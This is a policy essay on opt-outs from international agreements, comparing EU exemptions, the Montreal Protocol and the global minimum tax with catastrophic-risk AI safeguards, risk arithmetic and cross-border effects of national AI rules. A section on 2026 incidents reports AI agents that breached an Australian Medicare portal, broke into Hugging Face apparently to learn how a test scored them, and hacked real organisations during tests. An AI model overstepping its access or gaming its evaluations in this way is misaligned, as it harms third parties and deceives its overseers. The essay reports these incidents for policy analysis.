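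The weakness of the rules may matter more than any of this. Denmark could give up the exemption and still refuse to send any soldiers on EU missions, and its defence still depended on its own decisions and NATO's. The exemption had also affected other countries only slightly, mostly by depriving EU missions of some Danish troops and ships. A country may find it much harder to give up an opt-out from AI safeguards if those safeguards would stop its leading company from releasing a product.

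The same caution applies to the authors' forecast about closer defence cooperation among willing members, which the EU treaties allow. They thought this cooperation pointed to more opt-outs, perhaps including traditionally neutral countries such as Ireland. Ireland joined when the cooperation began in 2017, and after Denmark joined in 2023 only Malta remained outside. But the forecast concerned a defence policy in which governments gave up real power, and so far they have given up little.

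Denmark's other exemptions did not all end this way. Danes voted in December 2015 to keep their exemption from common rules on police and justice, for fear of losing control over immigration. Their exemption from EU citizenship became pointless when the other members moved to the Danish position and a later treaty stated that EU citizenship does not replace national citizenship.

### The ozone treaty and its trade bans

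European opt-outs rarely put the other members in danger. CFCs, gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Because one country's emissions thin the layer over every country, a country that stayed out of an agreement to stop using CFCs, unlike most European opt-outs, could harm those that had joined while also benefiting from their restraint.

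In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to cut CFCs. Countries that stayed out would also benefit from a repaired ozone layer, so on Kölliker's account we would expect the reluctant ones to have done so. They could even have made money by selling CFCs to customers the members no longer supplied.

Article 4 of the protocol took away part of that reward. From 1990, members had to ban imports of CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later exports of CFCs to them. They also had to list products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, and ban imports of those. The repaired ozone layer was still a public good, but members could now deny outsiders the trade that members had with one another.

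The ten-country example from the last section shows why such bans become more powerful as a treaty grows. There, an outsider was always 7 better off staying out of the safeguard than adopting it. Suppose each member now refuses to trade in certain goods with outsiders, and each refusal costs an outsider 1. With five members, an outsider loses 5 and still prefers to stay out. With eight members it loses 8, so it joins. Once enough countries are in, the others follow without anyone paying them. (The example leaves out what the ban costs the members themselves.)

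The Montreal Protocol could not take effect until at least eleven countries had ratified it, together accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled substances, so its first members already made up a large market. Duncan Brack wrote in *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol* (1996) that South Korea at first expanded its own production of CFCs, then joined because it would otherwise have lost export markets.

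By September 2009 every UN member state had ratified the protocol. No opt-outs from the original treaty remain, although its original members had good reason to expect free-riders.

The trade bans were one of several reasons the Montreal Protocol succeeded. The 1990 revision created a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries with low consumption also got ten extra years to comply. Chemical companies found substitutes fairly quickly. The United States, which used a great deal of CFCs, also had unusually strong reasons to act. Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), cites an American government estimate that cutting CFCs would bring the country about $1.4 trillion in benefits and cost $21 billion, even if no other country did anything.

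A country could also avoid the bans without joining the treaty. Members could trade with it if they determined at a meeting that it fully complied with the rules and it had supplied the data to prove it. The bans thus depended on a country's conduct, as the harm test does, and not only on whether it had joined.

Universal membership did not end cheating. Around 2018, scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again and traced much of the increase to eastern China, even though China had been a member for more than 25 years. Nobody would have noticed the rise without a network of stations measuring the air. Emissions fell again after the discovery.

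### The minimum tax and the American exemption

European plans to harmonise taxes had made little progress, because companies can move their profits to countries that stay out. To get round this problem, more than 130 countries and territories agreed in October 2021 that multinational companies with annual revenue of at least €750 million would pay at least 15 per cent tax on their profits in each country where they operate.

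The agreement does not depend on the cooperation of the low-tax country. Suppose a company earns 100 in a country that taxes it at 5 per cent, so that 10 is missing. The low-tax country may collect the missing 10 itself. If it does not, the country where the parent company is based may collect it. If that country does not either, the other countries where the company operates may share it between them. (Companies with real staff and buildings in the low-tax country can deduct something, which the example ignores.)

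A low-tax country therefore gains little by staying out, because the company pays the 10 anyway, either to that country or to another. Bermuda, which had long had no corporate income tax, introduced one of 15 per cent for large multinationals from 2025. As with the ozone treaty, the members had reduced what outsiders could gain.

The EU's own law on the tax also allowed a small opt-out. Members with no more than twelve large parent companies may wait six years before collecting the missing tax from companies' operations abroad. This fits the harm test fairly well, because a country with few parent companies has little missing tax to collect from them.

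The United States agreed to the plan in 2021 but never passed its rules into law. In January 2025 President Trump declared that the agreement had no force in the country. Other governments could then have used the plan to tax American companies on profits that the United States had left undertaxed. In May the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have raised taxes by up to 20 percentage points on investors from countries whose taxes it considered unfair. In late June, after reaching an understanding with the other G7 governments, the Treasury asked Congress to drop the measure. The G7 statement of 28 June 2025 proposed exempting American groups from the two rules that let other countries collect the missing tax.

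The wider group of 147 countries and jurisdictions agreed on a package along those lines on 5 January 2026. The parent country's right to collect, and the backstop right of other countries, no longer apply to groups based in a country whose own tax system meets certain conditions. The United States was the only country on the first list of qualifying countries. Low-tax countries can still collect the missing tax themselves, including from American companies.

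The argument for the exemption is that the United States already has minimum taxes. But it taxes most foreign profits together rather than country by country. Suppose an American company earns 100 in a country that takes 5 in tax and another 100 in a country that takes 25. Its average rate is 15 per cent, so it would owe almost nothing more to the United States. Under the rules for everyone else, it would owe another 10 on the first 100, to bring the tax there up to 15. A company based in a country without the exemption therefore has less to gain from a low-tax country than its American rival does.

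Interdependence was high here too, and the American opt-out survived for a different reason from the Danish one. The United States could hurt the insiders if they enforced the rule against it, while Bermuda had much more to lose from the new tax but no such leverage. The outcome depended more on power than on the size of the effects, although the exemption is recent and the group plans to review how it works by 2029.

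### What the theories predicted

The popular claim predicts that outsiders will join wherever interdependence is high. The other two theories' predictions can differ from this one and from each other. The 2014 model was written for the EU, so applying it to the last three cases extends it beyond its original scope.

| Case | Interdependence | What Kölliker's theory predicts | What the model by Schimmelfennig and colleagues predicts | Outcome |
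|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euro: Denmark and Sweden | High | They join, because members keep most of the benefits | They stay out, because many voters are hostile to sharing the currency | Both still outside in 2026, with Denmark tied to the euro |
| Banking union: Britain and Sweden | High | Unclear, because outsiders get the stability but not the common rescue money | They stay out | Britain stayed out until it left the EU; Sweden is still outside |
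| Danish defence exemption | Low, perhaps higher after the invasion of Ukraine | It stays out, so far as others' defence protects it anyway | It lasts while Danes are unusually hostile to shared defence | Ended in July 2022 |
| Ozone treaty | High | Outsiders stay out, unless trade bans cost them more than joining | Most countries join, because few voters object | Every country joined |
| Minimum tax: low-tax countries | High | They stay out, unless others can collect the missing tax | Unclear | Some, including Bermuda, adopted a 15 per cent tax |
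| Minimum tax: United States | High | It joins, because others can tax its companies | It stays out, because many voters and politicians object | Exempted in January 2026 |

The popular claim fits the euro, the banking union and the American exemption poorly. Kölliker's theory fits the cases where members found something to withhold from outsiders, but not those where voters or a powerful government objected. The 2014 model explains why reluctant voters keep a country out, but explains less about how members might change an outsider's mind.

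Six cases are too few for a proper test, and these six are well known because something interesting happened in them. The three European cases involve many of the same countries, so they provide less evidence than three independent cases would. A larger set might include many little-noticed agreements that every country joined, or agreements that failed before anyone could opt out.

Knowing the outcome can also bias judgments of how strong interdependence was. Interdependence in Danish defence was rated low in 2014, but after the referendum a rater might be tempted to call it high. The ratings in the table have the same weakness. Researchers could avoid it by measuring cross-border effects before governments decide, for instance by recording how many of the cyberattacks on a country involve models released abroad, and checking afterwards which countries joined.

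Bellamy and Kröger quote the political scientist John Erik Fossum and agree with him that the outcomes of differentiated integration "often reflect prevailing power constellations". The Danish and American exemptions are a particularly clear example. Denmark's survived partly because they put little burden on the other countries, and the American one because refusing it would have put a heavy burden on them. A country that hosts the leading AI developers would have a bargaining position much more like America's than Denmark's.

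## What happens when one country stays out of catastrophic-risk safeguards

A country with leading AI developers could probably refuse a shared safeguard and keep its trading partners. The added danger to other countries would depend on how different countries' efforts combine to keep everyone safe. Economists have studied this for sea walls, diseases and missile defence, and the way efforts combine varies greatly from case to case.

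### How separate efforts combine

Economists traditionally assumed that contributions to a public good simply add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets only what the smallest contribution provides. He imagined a low, round island whose residents each build the sea wall along their own land. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, however high the neighbours have built. Under the best-shot rule, everyone gets what the largest contribution provides. If several missile-defence batteries fire at one incoming missile, a single hit protects the whole city.

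Some goods also have a threshold, below which contributions achieve nothing. The economist Scott Barrett gives the particle physics centre CERN as an example in the opening chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). A partly built particle accelerator would have been useless, and no single country would have found it worthwhile to build CERN alone, so several shared the cost.

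Suppose three countries put efforts of 2, 5 and 8 into a safeguard, and the first then opts out and does nothing.

| How efforts combine | Safety with all three countries | Safety after the opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 15 | 13 |
| Weakest link | 2 | 0 |
| Best shot | 8 | 8 |
| Threshold of 14 | Reached | Missed |

The same opt-out can therefore ruin one safeguard and leave another untouched.

The rule also changes how tempting it is to opt out. Hirshleifer found that, compared with a good that depends on the sum of everyone's contributions, people undersupply a weakest-link good much less and a best-shot good more. On the island, suppose each metre of wall costs a resident 1 and is worth 1.5 to each of them if they all build it. A resident whose neighbours have built five metres would save 1 by stopping at four, but lose 1.5. Nobody can free-ride, because a low wall floods its owner too.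 With missile batteries, where only the best one counts, each resident would rather let somebody else pay for it.

A resident who expects a neighbour to build nothing has no reason to build either, so a weakest-link good depends on trust. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989), which Hirshleifer wrote with Glenn Harrison, tested the three rules in the laboratory. When people chose in turn, their behaviour strongly confirmed the theory under every rule. When they chose simultaneously, they only partly achieved the ideal outcome. Governments, too, would probably find it easier to keep up a weakest-link safeguard if they could see what the others were doing.

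Real cases are often less extreme. In *Transnational Public Goods* (2001), Daniel Arce and Todd Sandler also studied "weaker-link" goods, where the smallest effort matters most but larger efforts still help. Their examples include computer viruses, which can spread from a badly protected network but do less harm to a well-protected one. For such goods, they found arrangements that countries would have no incentive to break and that would leave them better off than acting separately.

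### Which rule fits which danger

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* draws lessons from climate change, nuclear safety and global health, but the effect of one country opting out differs among these problems. Emissions add up, so the climate suffers only slightly if one small country opts out. Nuclear material is only as safe as the worst-guarded store. Anyone who compares AI with one of these problems therefore also assumes something about what an opt-out would do.

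Misuse of published models is closest to a weakest-link problem. Somebody who wants help with a weapon will look for the most capable model without working safeguards, whichever country it came from. Similarly, Barrett classes defence against bioterrorism as a weakest-link good because a pathogen released in one country puts all the others at risk. He expects governments to spend too little on prevention, because each gets only a fraction of the benefit and can't rely on the others. They spend more on limiting damage at home, for instance by stockpiling vaccines.

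Barrett suggests that the weakest-link problem may explain an unusual rule at the World Health Organization (WHO). States normally have to choose to join a treaty, but the WHO's health regulations bind every member that does not explicitly reject them. An AI agreement could use the same default. It would bind governments that would otherwise have neglected to sign, though a government determined to stay out could still do so.

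Models that developers keep on their own computers fit the weaker-link description better. Users can move to the provider with the laxest checks, but that provider can still block them. A rival with stricter checks also helps, because it at least denies them a second source.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts in ways its operators did not intend and cannot stop. Each country that runs very capable systems adds its own chance of an accident, so the dangers add up roughly as emissions do. AI Impacts (2016) treated research on controlling such systems as a "single best effort", like deflecting an asteroid, because a solution found in one country would be available to all. The same post classed avoiding a race between governments as "mutual restraint", alongside bans on nuclear testing. A country that declined to fund the research would do little damage if others were funding it properly,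 but a country that refused the restraint could do a lot of damage.

A method for controlling AI also has to be used, since even a brilliant one would do nothing in a laboratory that ignored it. The same is true of polio vaccines. Researchers in the United States developed vaccines that protect children all over the world, a best-shot success. But eradicating polio depends on the weakest link, and Barrett notes in Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* that the virus persisted in places such as the border region between Afghanistan and Pakistan.

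One group can develop a shared defence, but many others have to adopt it for it to work. One good team can find a flaw in widely used software and write the repair, but hospitals everywhere have to install it. If somebody releases a disease, one company may develop a vaccine that is enough for the world, but a certain proportion of people must take it to stop the spread. A country that opts out of shared defences usually harms itself first, because its hospitals go unprotected. That is a much weaker reason to deny it an exemption than a dangerous release would be.

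### One careless country among ten

An example with invented numbers shows how much one country outside the safeguards can matter. Suppose ten countries run advanced AI systems, and shared safeguards keep the chance of a catastrophe starting in each of them at 0.1 per cent a year. The chance that all ten get through the year safely is 0.999 to the tenth power, or about 99.0 per cent, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 1.0 per cent.

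If one country stays out and its own chance of causing a catastrophe is 1 per cent a year, the total rises to about 1.9 per cent, and that country accounts for more than half of it. Over ten years, the chance of at least one catastrophe rises from about 9.5 per cent to about 17 per cent.

The other nine countries' safeguards still prevent most of the danger. If those nine gave up their safeguards as well, leaving all ten countries at 1 per cent, the combined annual risk would be about 9.6 per cent. One refusal is therefore a poor reason for the rest to abandon an agreement on preventing accidents.

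This result depends on treating the ten chances as independent. If instead they overlap completely, because the same attackers look for help everywhere and succeed whenever the most careless country lets them, the total danger equals the highest single figure. It is 0.1 per cent when all ten countries keep the safeguard and 1 per cent when one stays out. The other nine countries' safeguards then make no difference, since the danger would still be 1 per cent if they all dropped them. This is a weakest-link problem, and countries that restrict open models while a neighbour publishes them are in roughly this position.

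AI systems in different countries may also fail together if their developers build on the same components and inherit the same faults. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of work on AI safety and AI ethics, found only six papers linking the two fields on this kind of collective danger. Nobody can yet say with much confidence where the real risks lie between the two extremes.

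### Why it may stay out anyway

In a second invented example, a country that skips a safeguard earns an extra $1 billion a year and adds a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of a catastrophe that would cost the world $10 trillion. The country itself would bear 2 per cent of that loss.

The expected loss is $10 billion a year, of which $200 million falls on the country and $9.8 billion on everyone else. Since the country also gains $1 billion by staying out, a government that counts only its own citizens sees a net gain of $800 million and stays out, even though the world as a whole is $9 billion worse off.

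If ten such countries all skip the safeguard, each earns $1 billion and bears about $2 billion of the losses, yet any one of them would still gain $800 million by skipping it.

No country could safely stop vaccinating against smallpox while the virus survived anywhere. Barrett reports that eradicating it cost about $100 million more than keeping it under control would have, and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. The last country with smallpox therefore had a strong reason to eliminate it, though some poor countries lacked the means. The last country outside an AI safeguard, by contrast, may have plenty of means but no reason to join. Barrett would call the AI case a prisoner's dilemma and smallpox a coordination problem.

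In the example, a country benefits from keeping the safeguard if it would bear more than 10 per cent of the loss. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output and China about a sixth. If the damage were spread in proportion to output, skipping the safeguard would cost the United States about $2.5 billion a year in expected losses and China about $1.7 billion, both more than the revenue. A small country that bore 0.2 per cent would lose only $20 million, so on these figures small countries that attract developers have almost no selfish reason to keep the safeguard.

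Large countries may be less careful than this suggests. In the example, the revenue arrives every year and nothing goes wrong in 999 years out of a thousand, so a minister who drops the safeguard will almost certainly be out of office before anyone regrets it. The revenue could also be much larger than $1 billion.

If the probability were 0.01 per cent instead of 0.1, skipping the safeguard would break even for the world, leaving aside that a catastrophe cannot be undone. A country that wanted to stay out would only need to find an expert who believed the lower figure.

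### What crossed borders in 2026

In several incidents in 2026, an AI company's mistakes affected organisations that had no part in them. The three best-known involved AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision.

In the clearest cross-border case of the three, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Access alone may not have hurt any patient. But OpenAI is based in California, and the portal serves Australians, whose parliament has no say in how the company supervises its agents.

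Between 11 and 13 July, attackers broke into Hugging Face, a company with offices in New York and Paris whose site developers around the world use to share models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident (August 2026), OpenAI discovered only four days later, on 20 July, that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in a test had taken part, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scoring them.

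Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests the company had set up wrongly, Anadolu Agency reported. Malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Some of the tests dated back to April, so the public learned of them about three months or more later. Reuters reported that the company disclosed a fourth incident in September.

No country had opted out of anything in these cases. The developers were American companies testing their own systems, and no international agreement covered such tests. The incidents are good evidence that the effects can cross borders, but they don't indicate how much worse a country outside an agreement would be than a member. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) suggests that a shared rule could have helped, since it judges that existing methods could have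 prevented many recent incidents and that developers lack incentives to use them.

It also matters when a country reports a danger, because people cannot protect themselves from something they have not heard about. Barrett describes how the Chinese authorities kept the outbreak of the lung disease SARS secret, which let it spread abroad before other countries could defend themselves. China broke no legal duty, because the international rules of the time required reports on only plague, cholera and yellow fever, and SARS was new. An AI agreement that listed only the kinds of incident known in 2026 could have the same gap within a year or two.

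These break-ins are a long way from a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, divide the path into steps. A dangerous process has to have real effects, spread widely and defeat attempts to stop it. Civilisation then has to suffer large-scale harm and fail to recover. They insist that each step needs its own evidence, and that evidence for one step is not evidence for the whole path.

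The 2026 incidents support the early steps of the argument. Agents acted outside their tests and affected other people's systems, and in the Hugging Face incident hundreds of them acted together. People noticed and intervened, though, and the organisations kept working. A sceptic about catastrophe can accept everything in the incident reports, but can no longer claim that a developer's failures stay inside its own laboratory.

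### Which countries can do the harm

Most countries could stay out of safeguards on the most advanced models without endangering anyone, because nobody is building such models there. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 40 notable AI models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from the whole of Europe. The total danger would hardly change if Denmark refused a rule about training the largest models, but without the United States or China the rule would miss much of the training it was meant to govern.

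So the harm test has the odd effect of letting most governments leave the most important AI agreement while denying that freedom to the two that are hardest to hold to any commitment. The members could handle this with a conditional exemption that lets a country stay out as long as it hosts no developer above a certain size or capability. The EU similarly lets members with few large parent companies delay part of the minimum tax.

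The condition would be needed because a country outside the rules can attract developers. Shipping has had a similar problem for decades, since owners can register their vessels in whichever country has the easiest rules. Barrett's table, reproduced by AI Impacts, lists this reflagging as a weakest-link problem, meaning that one lenient registry is enough to undermine the rules.

A haven for training the largest models would be hard to set up and easy to detect, because it would need an enormous number of specialised chips, a great deal of electricity and engineers willing to move. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, noted that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands already restricted sales of some AI chips and chipmaking machines to China, so supplier countries have some control over where a training haven could appear. A haven for running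 or publishing a finished model needs much less. A modest data centre could serve customers abroad, and a company could publish weights from an ordinary office.

The number of countries that could build a dangerous model also grows with time. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. In a hypothetical case where a dangerous model costs $100 million to train today, reaching the same performance would cost about $10 million in two years and $1 million in four. A rule that works now if two governments follow it might need twenty to follow it before the decade is over.

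Open models speed this up, because a country that downloads one doesn't have to train its own. They are not far behind the best closed models. In late September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the Intelligence Index, which the company Artificial Analysis calculates from several tests. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the leading open-weight model, scored 46.3 by Xiaomi's own account, SiliconANGLE reported that month. Two more open models from China, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, scored 45 and 44.

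A gap of about 12 points is hard to convert into months. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems has also narrowed, from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025).

An open model may be good enough to help with weapons while still well behind the leading model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices with biological weapons. If open models reach the same level a few months or a year later, anyone can get similar help without the safeguards. Failing to rule out such help is much weaker evidence than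 finding it, and RAND's Guerra has stressed how much an attacker would still have to do. But closed models' safeguards seem to give defenders only limited time, which they need to use to prepare.

Once capable open models are widely available, it no longer matters much whether a country restrains its own developers, because people everywhere can already get the models. The more dangerous opt-outs are then from rules that require laboratories to check who is ordering genetic material, or police to act on attacks launched from the country. Even a small country with no AI companies could put others at risk by refusing these rules. Denmark's refusal, for example, would be nearly harmless under a rule about training but might be serious under one about screening DNA orders.

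### Does competition lower safeguards?

A country that stays out could also do harm by tempting others to follow. In the first example, the outsider raised the yearly danger from 1.0 to 1.9 per cent. If two more countries relaxed their safeguards to keep their developers from leaving, and each one's chance of causing a catastrophe also rose to 1 per cent, the total would be about 3.6 per cent. The harm test already counts the extra danger against those two countries, but members deciding on the first exemption should consider how likely others are to follow.

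*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* reports that the papers it reviewed on racing largely agree that competition undermines precautions, and disagree mainly about whether cooperation could be credible and enforceable. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that companies wanting to be careful face pressure from shareholders, and that governments might sign an agreement and continue in secret. These arguments from incentives are plausible, but agreement among the people making them does not measure how much competition weakens precautions.

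Governments do give competition as their reason for staying out. Abiri calls the belief that a country must give up oversight to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". He cites President Trump, who dismissed AI safeguards as threats to American technological leadership, and Vice President Vance, who warned in Paris in 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state-level AI rules, which did not become law. Supporters said it was necessary to avoid losing to China. OpenAI and Google also stressed global competition in their submissions on American AI policy that year.

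Politicians and companies may have other motives, as Abiri himself argues. Companies like having fewer rules, and a foreign rival gives them a convenient excuse to ask for that. If he is right, some of what looks like international pressure is ordinary lobbying, and companies would keep lobbying even if a treaty removed the foreign threat and, with it, their excuse.

He also doubts that dropping safeguards gives a country much advantage. If rivals catch up within months, the country has given up its protection for a very short lead. He cites a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, who found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner inventions. If AI rules are similar, a government would lose little competitiveness by keeping them, and a country that stays out should attract few developers.

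Environmental rules are an imperfect guide to AI, though, because a cement works is expensive to move and its product is expensive to ship, while an AI company can serve customers from almost anywhere. Strict rules could therefore drive away more business in AI than in cement. But governments of large markets can apply their rules to any company that sells there, as the EU does with its AI Act. A developer that moved to a country with looser rules would still have to meet the EU's requirements if it wanted European customers. This has little effect on a company that gives a model away, because it has no sales to lose.

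In 2025, companies added safeguards on biological weapons, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models. This does not look like a simple race to the bottom. Most of these measures were voluntary, so a company could drop them if it felt a rival gaining on it, though a few governments had begun to turn some into law.

There is much better evidence on how governments talk than on what competition makes them do. Researchers could improve the evidence on competition by following particular safeguards over time and checking whether countries weaken them after a rival does, or after a developer threatens to leave. For now, it seems reasonable to expect some countries to follow when a large country stays out, since governments already name their largest rival when they argue against rules. If a small country stayed out,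 few others would probably follow until a well-known developer moved there.

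## AI choices left to each country, and how far their effects travel

Most rules on AI have nothing to do with weapons or the largest models. They deal with matters such as privacy, labels on AI-made pictures and software that sorts job applications, and governments have to decide which of them need common rules at all. Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, examined nine areas of AI policy and rated how much states would gain by governing each one internationally. They looked at four factors:

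- Cross-border externalities: harm or benefit reaches people in other countries.
- Regulatory arbitrage: companies move to wherever the rules are loosest.
- Uneven governance capacity: some governments lack the experts or the money to do the job alone.
- Interoperability: national rules and technical standards have to fit together before a product can cross borders easily.

They found strong benefits in compute-provider oversight, content provenance, model evaluations, incident monitoring and risk management protocols, probably for different reasons in each area. Compute providers are cloud companies that rent out computers for training and running models. If one turns away a suspicious customer, the customer can try a company abroad, so strict oversight in one country invites arbitrage. Content provenance means marking a picture or recording to show where it came from. Interoperability matters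 most there, because a Danish newspaper must be able to read a mark that an American image generator added. Few governments employ people who can test an advanced model, so they gain by sharing evaluations. Incident monitoring warns countries about faults in products that they also use. Risk management protocols set out what a developer must do to keep a model safe, and a country with lax ones can both endanger its neighbours and attract their developers.

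Dennis and colleagues found lower or mixed benefits in data privacy, data provenance (records of where training data came from), chip distribution and bias mitigation. A country that protects personal data badly mostly harms its own residents. People also disagree about what is private and what counts as bias, so a common rule would leave many dissatisfied. Chip distribution seems more likely to affect other countries, since whoever gets the chips can train the largest models. But the few countries that control the supply may see little to gain from a wider agreement that gave their customers and rivals a say.

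The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names the same four factors. Stephen Clare worked on both publications, so this is not independent confirmation. The report also lists three drawbacks of coordination: it limits sovereignty, leaves less room to experiment with different rules, and can mean long negotiations between governments with different goals.

The harm test uses only the first factor and, where a country helps companies avoid other countries' rules, part of the second. The remaining factors can justify a common rule even if nobody abroad is in danger. *Position* (2026), which argues for shared technical standards, points out that one country may class an AI system as low risk and another as high risk. The developer then has to repeat its assessments and may struggle to sell abroad. That is a good reason to offer governments a common standard, but a country that declines it mostly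 burdens its own developers and customers.

Uneven capacity is also a poor reason to deny a country an opt-out. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. Shared software and training would probably help most of the others.

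A rating for a whole area can obscure large differences within it. Privacy was rated low or mixed for cross-border harm, but Clearview AI, an American company, built a face recognition database by copying billions of photographs from websites, including pictures of Europeans. Several European data protection authorities fined it but had few means of collecting from a company without European offices. Weak privacy law in one country can therefore expose people in another, although most privacy law has no such effect.

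### Police cameras and job applications

The effects of police face recognition can cross borders through shared databases, exports of the software, and cooperation between police forces. A 2024 EU regulation, Prüm II, lets police in member states search one another's facial images. A careless match in one country could lead officers in another to question the wrong person.

A government can do much to limit the effects of another country's facial recognition by refusing to buy the software and requiring its own officers to check a foreign match before they act on it. Both are fairly easy, and a country that can easily protect itself from an effect has a weak case for taking the choice away from its neighbour. Clearview is harder to guard against, because a person whose photograph is on the open internet can't do much to keep it out of a foreign database. A country may reasonably decide for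 itself where its police put cameras, but it has less claim to decide that the system may contain the faces of people in other countries.

Software that screens job applicants is easier to use across borders than a street camera. An employer can use it on applicants in several countries, and one vendor can supply employers worldwide. Applicants do not choose the software and may never learn which product was used.

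Shared software also makes mistakes harder to escape. If a qualified applicant has a 20 per cent chance of being wrongly rejected by each of five employers, and their mistakes are independent, all five will reject her about 0.03 per cent of the time. If all five use the same model and it makes the same mistake each time, the figure is 20 per cent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns more generally that when one model powers many applications, a fault in it can spread to all of them.

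The country where the applicant lives can still regulate the employers who hire there, whoever wrote their software. It can require them to test for discrimination and let applicants ask for a human decision. So the harm test leaves hiring mostly to each country. Remote work is an exception, since a foreign employer may be outside the jurisdiction of the applicant's government. Discrimination that violates basic rights remains wrong everywhere under the separate minimum of rights.

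### Political limits in exported models

Governments disagree about which speech to allow. Germany bans Holocaust denial and Thailand punishes insults to its king, while the United States permits both. Each country can set its own rule for AI assistants used within its borders, but a developer may build that rule into a model that people in other countries also use.

Researchers have measured the cross-border effects of national AI rules mostly in Chinese models, because China's restrictions are explicit. Providers of generative AI there must restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. They must also register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before a public launch. By November 2025, 611 services had done so, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* by CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia.

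In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu put 145 political questions to models developed in China and elsewhere. CEIAS reports refusal rates of 30 to 60 per cent for the Chinese models and 0 to 3 per cent for the Western ones. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers. The differences shrank on less sensitive questions, so Pan and Xu concluded that technology and markets could not fully explain them.

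In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to distinguish general caution about politics in any country from a particular concern with China. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, each in three versions that differed only in the pair of cities and the word for the government. The versions mentioned Beijing and Shanghai, Washington and Atlanta, or the invented towns of Kingsport and Fairhaven. The requests also varied in whether the activity supported or opposed the government, and whether the user wanted to state an opinion or mobilise other people, for instance through a petition campaign. With 18 topics, this made 216 political requests.

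The Chinese-developed models were much more likely to refuse when the cities were in China. They also refused requests to mobilise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the campaign supported the government. This matches earlier research on Chinese internet censorship, which found that officials tolerated a lot of criticism but suppressed posts that could bring crowds together.

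The evidence on overall differences between Chinese and American models is weaker. Liu and colleagues found that the gap in refusals was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests than for other harmful requests of similar severity. But they tested only four models from each country, and when they reassigned the labels "Chinese" and "American" in all 70 possible ways, about a quarter of the arrangements produced a difference at least as large. They do not claim that Chinese regulation caused the refusals, since the models also differ in training data and design.

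The experiment is mildly reassuring for people abroad, because a Chinese model would probably help a Dane with a petition in Copenhagen. The risk is greater for a Danish journalist writing about Beijing, a Chinese student in Copenhagen or anyone in Taiwan.

Some users will run into the limits without asking about politics. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested models on questions about company reports. The eight models from Chinese providers refused 18 times in 23,736 attempts, and the other models never refused. Three DeepSeek models accounted for 15 of the refusals, because each declined the same five questions about the drinks company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Refusals this rare would matter little to a bank, but they might matter to an analyst who covers Moutai.

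### Whether the limits travel with the model

Censorship can be in a model's weights or in a filter that the provider runs around the model. The filter stays with the provider's own service, but Liu and colleagues point out that censorship in the weights goes wherever the model is copied.

Evidence is mixed on whether censorship in DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, carries over to copies run elsewhere. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics to several models. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed markedly from those of the comparison models, most of them Western, but the answers from a copy on Amazon's cloud service did not. On 100 questions about American politics, neither version stood out. But *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which R1's censorship persisted across languages and passed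 to distilled models, which are smaller models trained on its answers. This would be unlikely if all the limits were in a filter.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) suggests that some of the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 may be in the weights and some outside them. Independent groups have retrained R1 on uncensored answers, or edited the weights most closely linked to the refusals, and report that it then answers political questions and keeps most of its abilities. A company abroad can therefore remove many of the limits if it knows about them and has the skill. This is easier because the weights are public, which also makes weapons safeguards easy to remove.

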